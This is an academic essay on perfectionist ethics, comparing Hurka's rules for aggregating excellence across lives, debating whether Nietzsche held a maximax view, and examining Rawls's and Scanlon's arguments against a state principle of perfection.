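Hurka's 1993 theory is neutral about time as well as about agents. Haji (1996) reports in *Consequentialist Perfectionism* that the goal the theory gives everyone covers all humans at all times, so a gain in someone's understanding in 2300 matters as much as one today.

The theory also tells people to maximise, so they can't stop once they have done well enough. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a translation of an essay from 2007, argues that aiming for "good enough" is plausible for pleasure but not for excellence. The Olympic motto, he points out, doesn't ask athletes to be moderately fast. (It's a good joke, but a motto for athletes is weak evidence about what people owe to strangers.)

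Hurka first combines the perfection a person has at different times into "lifetime value", then combines different people's lifetime values into "global value". Suppose the mathematician proves her theorem at 60 and spends her last ten years pottering in the garden. If lifetime value is a sum, those years add a little to it. If it's an average over the years, they lower it, and if only her best year counts, they make no difference. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, notes that many people think a career in sport or art is better if it ends near its peak, which fits averaging. But averaging everything good in her life would imply that it would be better for her to die at 60, and he finds that hard to accept.

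### Three worlds

The same rules can combine the perfection in different people's lives. Let $p_i$ be the perfection in person $i$'s life and $n$ the number of people. World A contains one life with a perfection of 100 and 99 lives at 10. World B contains 100 lives at 12, and World C contains a single life at 101.

| Rule | Formula | World A | World B | World C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
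| Sum | $\sum p_i$ | 1,090 | 1,200 | 101 | B, A, C |
| Average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum p_i$ | 10.9 | 12 | 101 | C, B, A |
| Maximax | $\max p_i$ | 100 | 12 | 101 | C, A, B |
| Sum of squares | $\sum p_i^2$ | 19,900 | 14,400 | 10,201 | A, B, C |

B is better than A on the sum and the average, because in moving from A to B, 99 people each gain two points and the genius loses only 88. A is better than B on maximax, which ranks outcomes by the perfection of the best individual. C comes first on both the average and maximax, although it contains less than a tenth of the perfection in A. If the scores are squared so that high ones count for more, A comes first.

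People who disagree about these rules can agree completely about how good it is to understand things and to achieve difficult goals. So a preference for a world with one superior mind and no one else comes from the rule for combining lives, not from valuing excellence. It comes mostly from averaging. If 99 people at 10 joined the one life in World C, the average would fall from 101 to 10.9, while the maximax score would stay the same and both sums would rise.

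The gap between the best lives in A and C is tiny, though, and a bigger gap changes one of the results. A superhuman mind with 300 points would score 90,000 on the sum of squares, easily beating both A and B. On the plain sum, it would need more than 1,200 points to beat them. Someone who adds up perfection might therefore have to choose a sufficiently superior mind over everyone else if the two couldn't coexist, but she would always think it better to have both.

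### What is wrong with each rule

A well-known problem with the sum is that enough lives with little excellence can outrank a smaller number of superb ones. A hundred lives that score 100 each add up to 10,000, so 10,001 lives that score 1 each would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant, and Hurka argued in 1993 that such conclusions are even more repellent for perfection than for other values. The sum also implies that people could greatly improve the world just by having many more children.

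Averaging avoids both results, but it implies that adding a person whose life is slightly below the average makes the world worse, even if she lives well and affects nobody else. Hurka observes that in some versions it would even be best to kill everyone below the average.

Maximax, which Hurka attributes to Nietzsche, favours inequality whatever people are like. Even if everyone had the same talents, a society would do best to pick a few people arbitrarily and devote all its efforts to them. Once those few had become as excellent as they could, it wouldn't matter what became of the rest. Under a lexical version, society would help the next best people, and so on down, but only once nothing more could be done for those above them.

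Another rule that Hurka examined in 1993, single-peak perfection, values the first achievement of a good above any later achievement of the same good. If the mathematician's rival finds her proof a year after she does, his proof adds less to the world than hers did. One simple way to write this is

$$\sum_k v_k\,[1 + r(n_k - 1)]$$

where $v_k$ is the value of achieving $k$ for the first time, $n_k$ is the number of people who achieve it, and $r$ is the fraction of the value that each repetition keeps. The ranking of the three worlds then depends on what people do in them. Suppose that everyone in B achieves the same things, that the ordinary people in A only repeat things the genius has also done, and that $r$ is 0.1. A then scores 199, B scores 130.8 and C scores 101. If nobody repeats anything, the scores are the same as on the sum, and B comes first. The rule suits discoveries better than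 it suits friendship or understanding, since a child who grasps why there are infinitely many primes doesn't seem to gain less because Euclid got there first.

In 1993 Hurka preferred a compromise between the sum and the average. He had proposed it ten years earlier in *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983), which starts from the thought that extra people add more value when there are few people than when there are many. A rule of this kind can multiply the average by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. If the first person adds 1 to this function and each extra person adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, the ceiling is 10, and B scores 120, A 109 and C 101. But if each extra person adds only 0.8 times as much, the ceiling is 5, and C comes first with 101 against 60 for B. The ranking therefore depends on a multiplier that a perfectionist cannot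 derive from the idea of excellence.

Hudson argues in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* that this compromise is no better than the rules it was meant to replace. Near the ceiling, an extra person hardly increases the function, so adding someone whose life is good but below average lowers the total, just as it lowers the average. Sider (1991), in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, replies that some compromises escape this objection. For example, a rule could rank lives from best to worst and give each one 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so that an extra good life would always raise the total. But such a rule brings back some of the elitism of maximax, because it favours the best lives, and it puts A (190) well above B (120).

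### Extra weight for greater perfection

Someone might favour the best lives on purpose, without going as far as maximax. Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a view on which everyone's perfection counts but greater perfections count for more. In the simple version, a life with twice as much perfection has twice the value, so the total is just the sum of everyone's perfection. In the complex version, such a life has more than twice the value, because each further unit counts for more the higher the person already is. If a life's value is the square of its perfection, for example, raising someone from 9 to 10 adds 19 to the total, and raising someone from 99 to 100 adds 199.

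Wall calls this view "prioritarian", though the word usually means the opposite. Prioritarians normally give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. They might add up square roots instead of squares, which would make the step from 9 to 10 worth about three times as much as the step from 99 to 100.

Wall illustrates the appeal of the view with Thomas Nagel, who thinks it is as important for a society to foster the best things as to spread what is merely good enough. Nagel adds that no egalitarianism can be right if it would let haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them. Great science might have been a more persuasive example, though people can want to support great scientists without giving extra weight to greatness. The plain sum already includes the scientists' own large amount of perfection and whatever other people learn from them. The extra weight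 makes a difference only when supporting the scientists reduces other people's perfection by at least as much as it produces, and few people who admire great science have that case in mind.

Adding up excellence still leads to Parfit's conclusion even if higher levels get extra weight. If we square each life's level before adding, a hundred lives at 100 total 1,000,000, so 1,000,001 lives at 1 would still be better. Only giving the highest goods infinite weight would prevent this, and Wall points out how implausible it is that seeing a Picasso could be infinitely better than seeing a Braque.

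### Equality

If the things most worth having are easy to share, maximising perfection needn't favour an elite. Spinoza thought understanding was easy to share in this way. A mathematician who explains her proof to a class doesn't understand it any less, and a student's good question may help her understand it better. The resources people need to gain understanding are harder to share, since an hour with a good teacher is an hour that someone else doesn't get. T.H. Green went further, arguing that inequality holds back everyone's development, including that of the rich.

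Hurka warns that philosophers are always tempted to make optimistic assumptions about the world so that they never have to choose between rival answers to hard questions. Green's claim seems to be an assumption of this kind, since ancient Athens had slaves and still produced Plato.

Perfectionists can also refuse to give greater perfections extra weight. Suppose a tutor has one free hour, in which she could raise a beginner from 9 points to 12 or an expert from 99 to 100. If the aim is to maximise the sum of everyone's points, she should teach the beginner, who would gain three points rather than one. If the aim is to maximise the sum of their squares, she should teach the expert, because his gain is worth 199 and the beginner's only 63. If it usually takes more resources to improve people who are already excellent, maximising the plain sum will tend to mean spreading resources fairly evenly.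 But this depends on the facts, since she should teach the expert on the plain sum too if he would go from 99 to 103 in the same hour.

A more reliable protection is a principle of equality that doesn't come from perfectionism. Such a principle might rank B above A even if B had a slightly smaller sum, but it would have to specify what should be equal. Equality of perfection itself would give a reason for reducing the genius in World A to 10 even if nobody else gained, which is unattractive. Equal access to schools and free time would not give a reason to do that.

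The order of the two steps also matters here. Hurka gives the example of mandatory retirement, which treats the old worse than the young at any given time but treats people equally over their whole lives if everyone retires at the same age. So an egalitarian who compares whole lives can accept it, but one who compares people at each moment will object.

### Limits and permissions

Even if C were better than A, it wouldn't follow that anyone may kill the hundred people in A to make room for the one in C. Hurka describes a view on which we have a duty to promote what is good and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. The stronger duty can protect knowledge and virtue as well as life, and it can make it wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five others. A perfectionist can hold this view without changing her ranking of the three worlds.

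Wall suggests that such limits might come from the perfectionist goods themselves, because people can't have friendship or community without treating others with respect. This seems to give too little protection, since someone can be an excellent friend and still treat strangers appallingly. It's simpler to take the limits from moral principles other than perfection, which Wall also allows.

Perfectionists can also let people favour their own perfection to a reasonable degree. Suppose the mathematician may give her own perfection five times the weight of anyone else's. She may then spend an evening on work that is worth 10 points to her even if teaching would be worth 40 to her students, but not if it would be worth 60. Wall thinks this kind of permission fits broad perfectionism better than narrow. If the goal is to develop human nature, it is somewhat puzzling why her own development should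 matter more to her than anyone else's, but it is natural for her to care especially about her own success in life. Hurka argues in a 2012 chapter (abstract on PhilPeople) that permissions to do less than the best are basic and don't result from a conflict between self-interested and impartial reasons.

A permission of this kind needs to be paired with a limit on what people may do to one another. Otherwise, Wall notes, it seems to allow people to harm others for the sake of their own perfection. Suppose that in World A the 99 ordinary people would fall from 10 to 0 if they gave up their own projects to work for the genius, and she would rise from 100 to 1,500. The total would rise by 410, so a strict maximiser must tell them to do it. But each of them would be giving up 10 points of her own to add about 14 to the genius's score. If they may give their own perfection five times the weight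 of anyone else's, they may refuse, and the limit would forbid the genius to force them.

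## Nietzsche and the claims of the highest individuals

Under maximax, the 99 ordinary people in World A may not refuse to work for the genius, because their own perfection counts for nothing. Hurka argued in 2007 that Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, accepted maximax from his early writings to his last. Some other readers think Nietzsche was calling on everyone to improve, while others think he was describing an ideal that a few people might set themselves and that binds nobody else.

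Nietzsche's view is hard to establish partly because he mostly wrote in short, polemical sections. Several of his bluntest remarks about power also come from *The Will to Power*, which editors assembled from his notebooks after his death. Those remarks are weaker evidence of his considered view than the books he finished.

### Power in humans, molluscs and stones

In the first part of his essay, Hurka asks what Nietzsche thinks is good. Hurka considers it uncontroversial that Nietzsche is a broad perfectionist, and many readers think he is a narrow one too. On that interpretation, the will to power is fundamental to human beings, and the best people are the most powerful. But in *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes will to power as the essence of the whole world. In Hurka's example, a human being has more of it than a mollusc, and a mollusc has more than a stone. Hegel's philosophy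 has a similar structure, in which everything expresses a single Spirit more or less adequately.

This standard is about as species-neutral as possible. It also fails the test for human nature in Hurka's own 1993 theory, which kept only the properties that humans have because they are alive. In one notebook entry, Nietzsche proposed a numerical scale of force for ranking values, but he never constructed one.

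In another note, Nietzsche claims that nothing in life has value except the degree of power, assuming that life itself is will to power. If he means that the value of power follows directly from this fact about life, Hurka thinks he is making a familiar mistake. Nietzsche could avoid it by adding a separate principle that developing one's essential properties is good, but Hurka admits that the texts don't show which he had in mind. Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as Perfectionist*, finds no sign that Nietzsche accepted such a principle. He points to section 301 of *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche writes that nature is always without value and that human beings gave it whatever value it has now.

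The theory also has an internal problem. In *On the Genealogy of Morality*, Nietzsche claims that every animal instinctively seeks the conditions in which it can feel most powerful. Yet he thinks people often settle for less, nursing a resentment, for instance, instead of developing their abilities. If everyone always aims at the most power, it's hard to see why anyone would do this. John Richardson, who also reads Nietzsche as a narrow perfectionist, distinguishes active from reactive forms of power, but Hurka replies that this doesn't explain why people would prefer the reactive ones.

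Hurka thinks Nietzsche should drop the claim that everyone aims at power. A thing can have a property essentially without striving for more of it, as gold has its atomic structure. Similarly, all human action might exercise power, because it changes the world to suit some goal, even if few people want power as such. Redirecting human activity for centuries would still exercise more power than tying one's shoelaces.

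### No help from evolution or history

This advice fits a part of Nietzsche's thought that Hurka particularly admires. Nietzsche rejects the comforting belief, which many perfectionists have held, that the world tends towards their ideal. Hegel and Marx thought that history was moving towards the full development of human powers, and others have thought that people naturally want to develop their powers, or enjoy nothing more.

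Nietzsche thinks natural selection works against the highest types. In *Twilight of the Idols* he argues that the weak keep overcoming the strong because they are more numerous and cleverer. *Beyond Good and Evil* adds that more capable people need more complicated conditions to succeed, and so succeed less often. A possible great composer needs an instrument, a teacher, years of free time and the temperament to use them, and lacking any one of these may stop him. People with simpler needs fail less often. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it applies to history as well as to biology, since a society can grow richer and more orderly without meeting the special conditions its most gifted members need.

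Nobody would need to make sacrifices for the best individuals if they appeared and flourished by themselves, but Nietzsche thinks that so far they have mostly been lucky accidents. In his early essay *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874), he concludes that humanity should deliberately create the conditions in which great individuals can arise.

Nietzsche also denies that the best life is the most pleasant one. Aristotle thought that good people enjoy acting well, but Nietzsche thinks great achievements require great suffering. On Hurka's reading, suffering is valuable only as a means. A person who pursues a difficult goal for decades has to be hard on herself, because she has impulses that would lead her elsewhere, but nothing of value would be lost if she could do the same work without the pain.

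Bernard Reginster connects suffering with achievement more closely. Katsafanas (2009), in a review of *Nietzsche and Morality*, explains that for Reginster the will to power is the desire to overcome resistance. Anyone who wants to overcome resistance must also want there to be some, so the powerful person wants a degree of frustration. This resembles Bradford's view that effort makes an achievement valuable, and it explains why Nietzsche admired creative work so much. But Reginster's account explains the value of difficulty better than the value of suffering in general. It's not clear that a toothache is the right kind of resistance, in the way that a composer's struggle with a fugue is.

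### The goal and the measure of greatness

In the second part of his essay, Hurka argues that Nietzsche gives everyone the same goal, the perfection of the best. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (section 258), Nietzsche describes a healthy aristocracy that accepts the sacrifice of countless people, who must become slaves and instruments for its sake. In a note in the *Genealogy*, he treats the well-being of the majority and that of the few as opposed standards of value, and mocks those who assume the first is higher. He is most direct in *The Will to Power* (section 766), where he calls it a basic error to place the goal in the herd rather than in individuals, since the herd is only a means.

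Maximax, the view that only the best people's perfection matters, would explain why Nietzsche praises egoism in some people and condemns it in others. In *Twilight of the Idols* he writes that selfishness is worth as much as the person who has it. Under maximax everyone has the same goal, but the best should pursue it mostly by looking after themselves, apart from respecting their equals, and everyone else should pursue it by looking after the best.

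Walter Kaufmann, an influential translator of Nietzsche, suggested a milder explanation: Nietzsche may have ignored most people because he thought their lives had no value, and the sum of zeros is zero. Hurka answers that the aristocrats of section 258 *reduce* other people to incomplete human beings, which they could do only if those people had some perfection to lose. This is a good reply if Nietzsche agrees with the aristocrats.

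The third part concerns how to recognise greatness. Hurka thinks Nietzsche judges a person's goals by their reach and their unity, which Hurka calls extent and dominance in his own theory. Nietzsche admires people who can make a promise and keep it years later, and looks forward to rulers whose plans will take millennia. He also admires a person who brings all her strengths and weaknesses under a single taste, and says that whether the taste is good or bad matters less than one might think. But he doesn't want the unity of a narrow life, and he despises specialist scholars as fragments of human beings. He would probably have had mixed feelings about a mathematician who spent thirty years on one theorem.

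On Hurka's reading, Nietzsche gives knowledge no value in itself. Nietzsche says that the falsity of a belief is no objection to it, and asks whether the belief promotes life. He also thinks people act best when they act unconsciously. These views set him apart from most other perfectionists. He values intelligence at most for what people do with it, so he can't be cited in support of the view that it is good in itself.

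Nietzsche also doesn't require great people to be good. Power over others can be cruel or kind, and neither reach nor unity depends on which. Hurka counts this as an advance, because it separates what is good in a person's life from how she should treat others. But judging people by such features alone creates a problem, which Neil Sinhababu pointed out to Hurka. Nietzsche believed that Christian morality came from a "slave revolt in morals", in which resentful, powerless people overturned their masters' values. Whoever started the revolt affected millions of people for centuries, so judged by reach they should be among the greatest people who ever lived, but Nietzsche plainly doesn't think so.

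Hurka suggests that Nietzsche could avoid this problem by saying that an activity might lose value either because it comes from weakness or because it aims to hold back excellent people. But Hurka concedes that Nietzsche never clearly chose either option, and each adds something to the simple test of how far a person's goals reach and how well they fit together.

Katsafanas raises the more basic question of why anyone should care whether her own goals are unified and far-reaching, let alone whether someone else's are. He complains that Hurka's essay doesn't answer it. Reginster can at least answer that people's deepest motive is to overcome resistance. That may give someone a reason to take on difficult projects of her own, but it gives her much less reason to serve another person's.

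### Living for the rarest exemplars

The best-known evidence for maximax is a passage in section 6 of *Schopenhauer as Educator*. Nietzsche asks how an individual's life can have the highest value and deepest significance. He answers that the individual must live "for the good of the rarest and most valuable exemplars" rather than for the good of the majority. John Rawls cited the passage in 1971 as a striking case of elitism. Stanley Cavell replied in 1990, drawing on the work of his student James Conant, who later published a longer defence of their reading.

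Conant starts with the German word *Exemplare*, which the translation Rawls quoted renders as "specimens". *Nietzsche's cultural elitism* (Rowthorn, 2017) explains why Conant thinks the translation matters. A collector keeps a specimen of a raven to compare with specimens of other kinds, such as a hummingbird. If great people are specimens, it's natural to think that they belong to a different kind from the rest of us, who can only serve them. An exemplar, by contrast, is someone of our own kind who has cultivated abilities that everyone shares, and whose example we can follow.

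Conant also argues that genius, in this essay, means the "productive uniqueness" that everyone has. It is already distributed equally, so society can't maximise it by concentrating on a few people, and each of us has to develop her own.

The lines that follow the passage support his reading. A person who has entered what Nietzsche calls the circle of culture sees above himself "something higher and more human than I am". He asks everyone to help him attain it, and promises to help others who feel as he does. Cavell takes this higher thing to be the speaker's own future self. Lorenzini (2024), in *Nietzsche's Genealogical Perfectionism*, adds that Cavell and Conant see in the essay the influence of Ralph Waldo Emerson, whom Nietzsche had read and admired since he was young. As Cavell understands Emerson's perfectionism, there is always a further self to reach, and no final or perfect one.

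Hurka's reply about the word *Exemplare* is strong. The sentences that Rawls and Conant quote are about a page apart, and the text between them is about biology. Nietzsche uses the same word there for ordinary members of plant and animal species, so it can't refer only to inspiring geniuses. He also says that a species' highest members are what matter, not the well-being of the mass. Rowthorn counts 33 uses of "genius" in the essay and finds that 18 refer to a specific person. Only one, near the beginning, is easy to read in Emerson's way. The essay also describes second- and third-rate talents who find meaning in helping to prepare for the genius.

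In *Human, All Too Human*, written a few years later, Nietzsche attacks the idea that great people have a miraculous gift. But Rowthorn points out that Nietzsche keeps mentioning gifted people in the same book, and that equal talent wouldn't rule out elitism. Suppose we had £1 million to divide among a million equally talented people. Giving ten of them £100,000 each would probably produce more great work than giving everyone £1.

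Conant's reading is therefore hard to accept as a whole. Lorenzini, who has some sympathy with it, thinks it is a stretch to call Nietzsche's perfectionism democratic. Vaccari (2010), in *The perfectionist dimension in Friedrich Nietzsches's critique of morality*, follows Conant and conjectures that the same kind of perfectionism is present in all of Nietzsche's work, but Hurka objects that Conant himself hardly considers the later anti-egalitarian texts. Still, Conant and Cavell are right that Nietzsche asks the essay's readers to change themselves. In section 5, he says the task is to produce the philosopher, the artist and the saint "within us and without us" (quoted in Rutherford), which doesn't sound like a demand that most people give up on their own perfection.

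Rowthorn proposes a compromise reading in which Nietzsche wants a cultural elite whose helpers serve it willingly because the service gives their lives meaning. The state can't be trusted to organise this, since it needs talented people for its own purposes. Nietzsche's friend Heinrich Köselitz gave him this kind of devoted help, and Nietzsche had once been ready to do the same for the composer Richard Wagner. The reading fits *Schopenhauer as Educator* well but the later works less so, and Rowthorn accepts that these tend to favour an elitism imposed by force.

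### An ideal for a noble type

Rutherford agrees with Hurka that Nietzsche is no egalitarian, but denies that he has a moral theory of the kind Hurka describes. He examines three of the Nietzsche texts Hurka relies on. *Schopenhauer as Educator* relies on the idea that nature has the goal of understanding itself, which Nietzsche later gave up. In section 258 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes what a healthy aristocracy has to believe about itself, without saying that the belief is true. Rutherford notes that the French aristocracy's victims disagreed with it. The note in the *Genealogy* contrasts two viewpoints without proving that either is correct.

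His main objection is to the shared goal. Nietzsche attacks moralities that require people to sacrifice their own good for others, and maximax would require nearly everyone to do that, for the benefit of the strong instead of the weak. Hurka can answer that Nietzsche objected only to the sacrifice of the *best* people. That fits what Nietzsche says about selfishness, but it doesn't show that he thought the rest had a moral reason to agree to the arrangement.

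Rutherford's alternative begins with what Nietzsche calls the noble way of valuing. Noble people call themselves good first and only then think about what is bad. They feel far above the crowd and don't seek anyone's approval for their values. The original nobles directed their sense of distance at their inferiors, but in section 257 Nietzsche describes a later form of it, a longing to widen the distances within one's own soul. Someone with this longing forms an ideal of what she could become and holds herself to it, which requires courage, honesty and a capacity for solitude. The ideal has to be her own, and in *The Gay Science* (section 335) Nietzsche says it could never be someone else's, much less everyone's.

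| Claim | Published works | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Power is the essence of things and the measure of value | *Beyond Good and Evil* 36 and 186 for the essence | *The Will to Power* 55, 693 and 710 |
| Only the perfection of the best counts | *Schopenhauer as Educator* 6, *Beyond Good and Evil* 258, the *Genealogy*'s note | *The Will to Power* 766 |
| The exemplar calls each reader to a higher self | *Schopenhauer as Educator* 1, 5 and 6, *Human, All Too Human* 162 | Little or nothing |
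| Noble individuals set their own ideals | *The Gay Science* 301 and 335, *Beyond Good and Evil* 257 and 260 | Late notes on kinds of ideals |

The notebooks matter most to the claim that power measures all value. Hurka's case for maximax doesn't depend on them, but section 766 of *The Will to Power* helps him because Nietzsche doesn't attribute the thought there to an aristocrat or anyone else. Rutherford doesn't discuss this section, and he grants that criticising three passages can't rule out support elsewhere. Rutherford could still say that section 766 expresses Nietzsche's own noble point of view.

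The two readings are also less opposed than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* attributes to Nietzsche both an implicit consequentialist perfectionism and the view that there are no objective values. He might care only about the best people and think that this reflects his own way of valuing. Hurka would then be largely right about what Nietzsche values, and Rutherford right that Nietzsche has no basis for telling everyone else to value it too. This combined view seems to fit the texts better than either reading alone.

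### Beings higher than humans

If maximax is correct, there's no obvious reason to limit it to humans. Hurka applies it to the members of a society, but a measure that covers molluscs and stones can also cover beings more powerful than we are. If one existed, its perfection would be all that counted, and human lives would matter only as means to it. Superior intelligence alone wouldn't give it this position. Aristotle's god has the best possible mind, but it has no plans and no goals left to reach, so by Nietzsche's measure it achieves nothing.

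Nietzsche's name for something higher than humanity is the *Übermensch*, translated as "overman" or "superman". In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet tells a crowd that human beings are something to be overcome, and that they will seem to the Übermensch as apes seem to them. He says he loves those who work to build a house for the Übermensch and prepare the earth, the animals and the plants for him, and so want their own downfall. Hurka cites this as evidence that lesser people should sacrifice themselves for the best.

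In the speech, Zarathustra praises people who choose to sacrifice themselves, but he doesn't say that everyone has a duty to do so or that anyone may force them. He is also a fictional character, so his views may not be Nietzsche's. And he says very little about what the Übermensch will be like.

It isn't clear that the Übermensch belongs to another species. Nietzsche's comparison with apes suggests that he does, as does the remark in *Schopenhauer as Educator* about a species that is about to pass over into a higher one. But near the beginning of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche says he is asking what type of human being we should want, not what should succeed humanity in the order of living things. He adds that higher types have already appeared by luck in many places, and that they are a kind of Übermensch compared with humanity as a whole. On this evidence, the Übermensch is a rare sort of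 person, and the texts don't support the idea that Nietzsche wanted a different kind of being to replace us.

On Conant's reading, a being of another kind couldn't have the claim on us that an exemplar has. An exemplar shows me what I could become, so a mind whose abilities I could never develop would be a specimen to me, as a hummingbird is to a raven. Aristotle similarly thought that a friend would wish someone the greatest goods he could have while remaining human.

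On Rutherford's reading, higher beings would have no claim on us, since their ideals would be theirs alone. They might regard themselves as the purpose of human society, as the old aristocrats did, and we could disagree without being mistaken. But if there are no objective values, they wouldn't be mistaken either, so we couldn't prove them wrong by appealing to the equal worth of every person.

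## Rawls's rejection of the principle of perfection

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains how a society can refuse to serve its highest individuals without claiming that everyone's life is equally excellent. In section 50 of the book, which first appeared in 1971, he considers whether promoting excellence should be a principle of justice and concludes that it shouldn't. He still thinks that one person's work is often plainly superior to another's, and that people's activities differ vastly in value.

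### Strict and moderate principles

On the strict version of what Rawls calls the principle of perfection, a society should arrange its institutions and define its members' duties solely to maximise human excellence in art, science and culture. Rawls quotes Nietzsche's remark about living for the rarest exemplars as an example. On the moderate version, which Rawls finds in Aristotle, excellence is one consideration among several, and people must use judgement to weigh it against the others.

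A moderate perfectionist may still give excellence great weight. Someone who thinks Greek philosophy and art justified slavery, supposing they depended on it, lets excellence override liberty. Someone else might use the principle only to limit redistribution, holding that once everyone's basic needs are met, the state should keep some money for the arts and sciences even if sharing it out would make people happier. Rawls considers this view far more reasonable than strict perfectionism. He notes that it gives excellence more weight as a society grows richer and fewer basic needs compete with it.

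### The argument from the original position

Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, their talents, or their ideas about what makes life worth living. He calls this imaginary situation the original position, and he thinks the principles of justice are the ones people would agree to there if each tried to do as well for herself as she could.

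The strict principle needs a way to rank different kinds of achievement and add up their values, and the people in the original position (the "parties") share no such measure. They know they may have religious, moral or cultural commitments they can't put at risk, but they don't know which ones. If they adopted a measure that ranked mathematics far above everything else, one of them might turn out to be a mathematician and do very well, while another might turn out to be a nun whose convent the state wants to close to turn the building into a mathematics institute. Making the measure more precise wouldn't reassure them, since they still couldn't tell how their own aims would score on it. Rawls concludes that they could agree only on the greatest liberty for each person that is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else.

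This conclusion depends on the parties' refusal to gamble. In one version of World A, 99 ordinary people give up all their perfection so that a genius can reach 1,500. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the hundred, and who cared only about her expected perfection, would accept this arrangement because it raises the average from 10.9 to 15. Rawls's parties reject it because perfection is not their aim and they won't risk their freedom for a standard they may not share.

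Rawls also argues that the strict principle is an insecure basis for equal rights, even among people with equal abilities. For example, a society might have two research grants to divide between two equally able scientists. If a scientist's first grant adds 10 points of perfection and a second adds 6, the principle requires giving them one each, for a total of 20 points. If a second grant adds 12, it requires giving both to one scientist, for a total of 22. Rawls sees little reason to assume that returns diminish as they do in the first case. Hurka is more optimistic in his 1993 book, where he argues that perfectionism tends to favour a fairly equal distribution of resources. Even if Hurka is right, Rawls can object that people's basic rights shouldn't depend on this tendency.

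Rawls thinks people have equal rights because they are all "moral persons", meaning they have a coherent set of aims and a capacity for a sense of justice. Their equal rights don't depend on their being equally excellent, so he can admit that the mathematician's work is worth more than her neighbour's and still deny that she should have more liberty.

Rawls's case against the moderate principle is weaker, and he admits that moderate views are hard to argue against when they give excellence a modest weight. He says that the parties would still have no basis for including excellence among their principles, and that standards of excellence are too unsettled to guide public decisions. He suspects that people appeal to these standards when they lack better arguments. For example, someone who can't show that a sexual relationship harms anyone may still demand a ban on the grounds that it is degrading.

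Rawls's complaint about imprecision here is a little awkward, because two pages earlier he says that judgements of value aren't necessarily too vague to serve as a basis for assigning rights. The two remarks are compatible if people can judge excellence reliably only within a tradition. Mathematicians often agree about which of two proofs is better, but they have no special skill at comparing a proof with an opera. A minister who has to divide a budget between mathematics and opera needs that skill. But ministers also have to compare hospitals with roads, and nobody thinks the difficulty of that comparison is a reason to fund neither.

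### Paying for culture

Under Rawls's principles of justice, people may pursue excellence by forming associations for art or science, just as they form churches, and supporting them with their earnings and with gifts. But they may not use the state's power to gain more liberty or a larger share of resources on the ground that what they do is more valuable.

He also allows some public funding through what he calls the exchange branch, a part of government through which citizens agree to tax themselves for things they want. Suppose the mathematics institute costs £1 million a year and 10,000 citizens would each pay up to £120 to have it. Each may still not contribute, hoping that the others will pay or fearing that they won't. The state can solve this by collecting £100 from each. Rawls doesn't object even if the citizens want the institute for perfectionist reasons, because the state takes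 only what they have agreed to pay.

If just 5,000 people are willing to pay £120 each, they can raise £600,000. The state may not take the other £400,000 from citizens who get nothing in return if its only reason is that mathematics is good in itself. It could do so if the institute helped to secure everyone's equal liberties or served the long-term interests of the worst off. A Rawlsian society could therefore spend heavily on mathematics that leads to better medicine, but pure mathematics with no such benefits would depend on voluntary contributions.

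### What the argument assumes

None of this shows that the mathematician's theorem isn't worth proving, so section 50 gives no reason to reject perfectionism as a theory of value. It also doesn't rule out perfectionism in private life. In the next section, Rawls argues that a legislator can't follow Rawls's principles of justice and also vote for whatever maximises utility, because the two will sometimes require opposite votes. The same reasoning would apply to a legislator who wanted to maximise excellence. But Rawls says that a principle of utility is compatible with justice outside people's institutional roles, and presumably a principle of perfection would be too.

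Even as an argument about institutions, Rawls's argument may assume too much. If some goals are more valuable than others, it is unclear why the parties in the original position shouldn't know which ones. A panel choosing medicines for a hospital would be told which ones work. Thomas Scanlon raises this objection in *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973) and agrees that it would look ad hoc to design the original position merely to exclude perfectionism.

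Scanlon offers a better reason for the design, which is that a society should be able to justify its institutions to each member by what they do for her good, as she herself assesses it. A perfectionist who closes the convent may instead appeal to the value of mathematics, which does nothing for the nun. Scanlon regards this requirement as an alternative to the perfectionist's ideal of social life and says that it doesn't refute perfectionism, which seems right. Someone who believes that great mathematics is worth some unwilling people's sacrifices will reject Scanlon's requirement along with Rawls's conclusion, and nothing in the original position shows that she is mistaken.

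The parties' list of goods raises a similar doubt. The parties don't know their own ideals, so Rawls supposes they want more rather than less of certain "primary goods", such as liberty, opportunity, income and the social bases of self-respect, which are useful whatever their aims turn out to be. Kis, in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that this assumption requires the primary goods to be neutral, and bases his criticism on the resulting difficulty. Early critics had questioned their neutrality. Adina Schwartz imagined someone who discovers that she is a socialist and would rather live in a society that cared less about wealth. Thomas Nagel thought the list favours individualistic ways of life over those that depend on relations between people. Excellence can depend on other people too, since a composer with a good income still can't hear her symphony if her society has no orchestras.

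Rawls openly relies on an ideal of his own. He contrasts his principles with those that depend only on how much people's desires are satisfied and how that satisfaction is distributed. Bentham applied such a principle when he said that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if people enjoy it equally. Rawls gives no value to satisfying desires that conflict with justice, and he wants society to encourage a sense of justice in its members. He thinks his view differs from perfectionism because he doesn't start from a standard of human excellence.

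Collis Tahzib changed these starting points to test how much depends on them. In *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022), the parties want to flourish, and they know that some ways of life offer more flourishing than others. They don't know which way of life they will have, but they can agree that neither a drug addict nor Rawls's grass-counter flourishes. Tahzib argues that they would first choose equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, much as Rawls's parties do. They would then let the state give up some further economic equality for policies that promote good lives.

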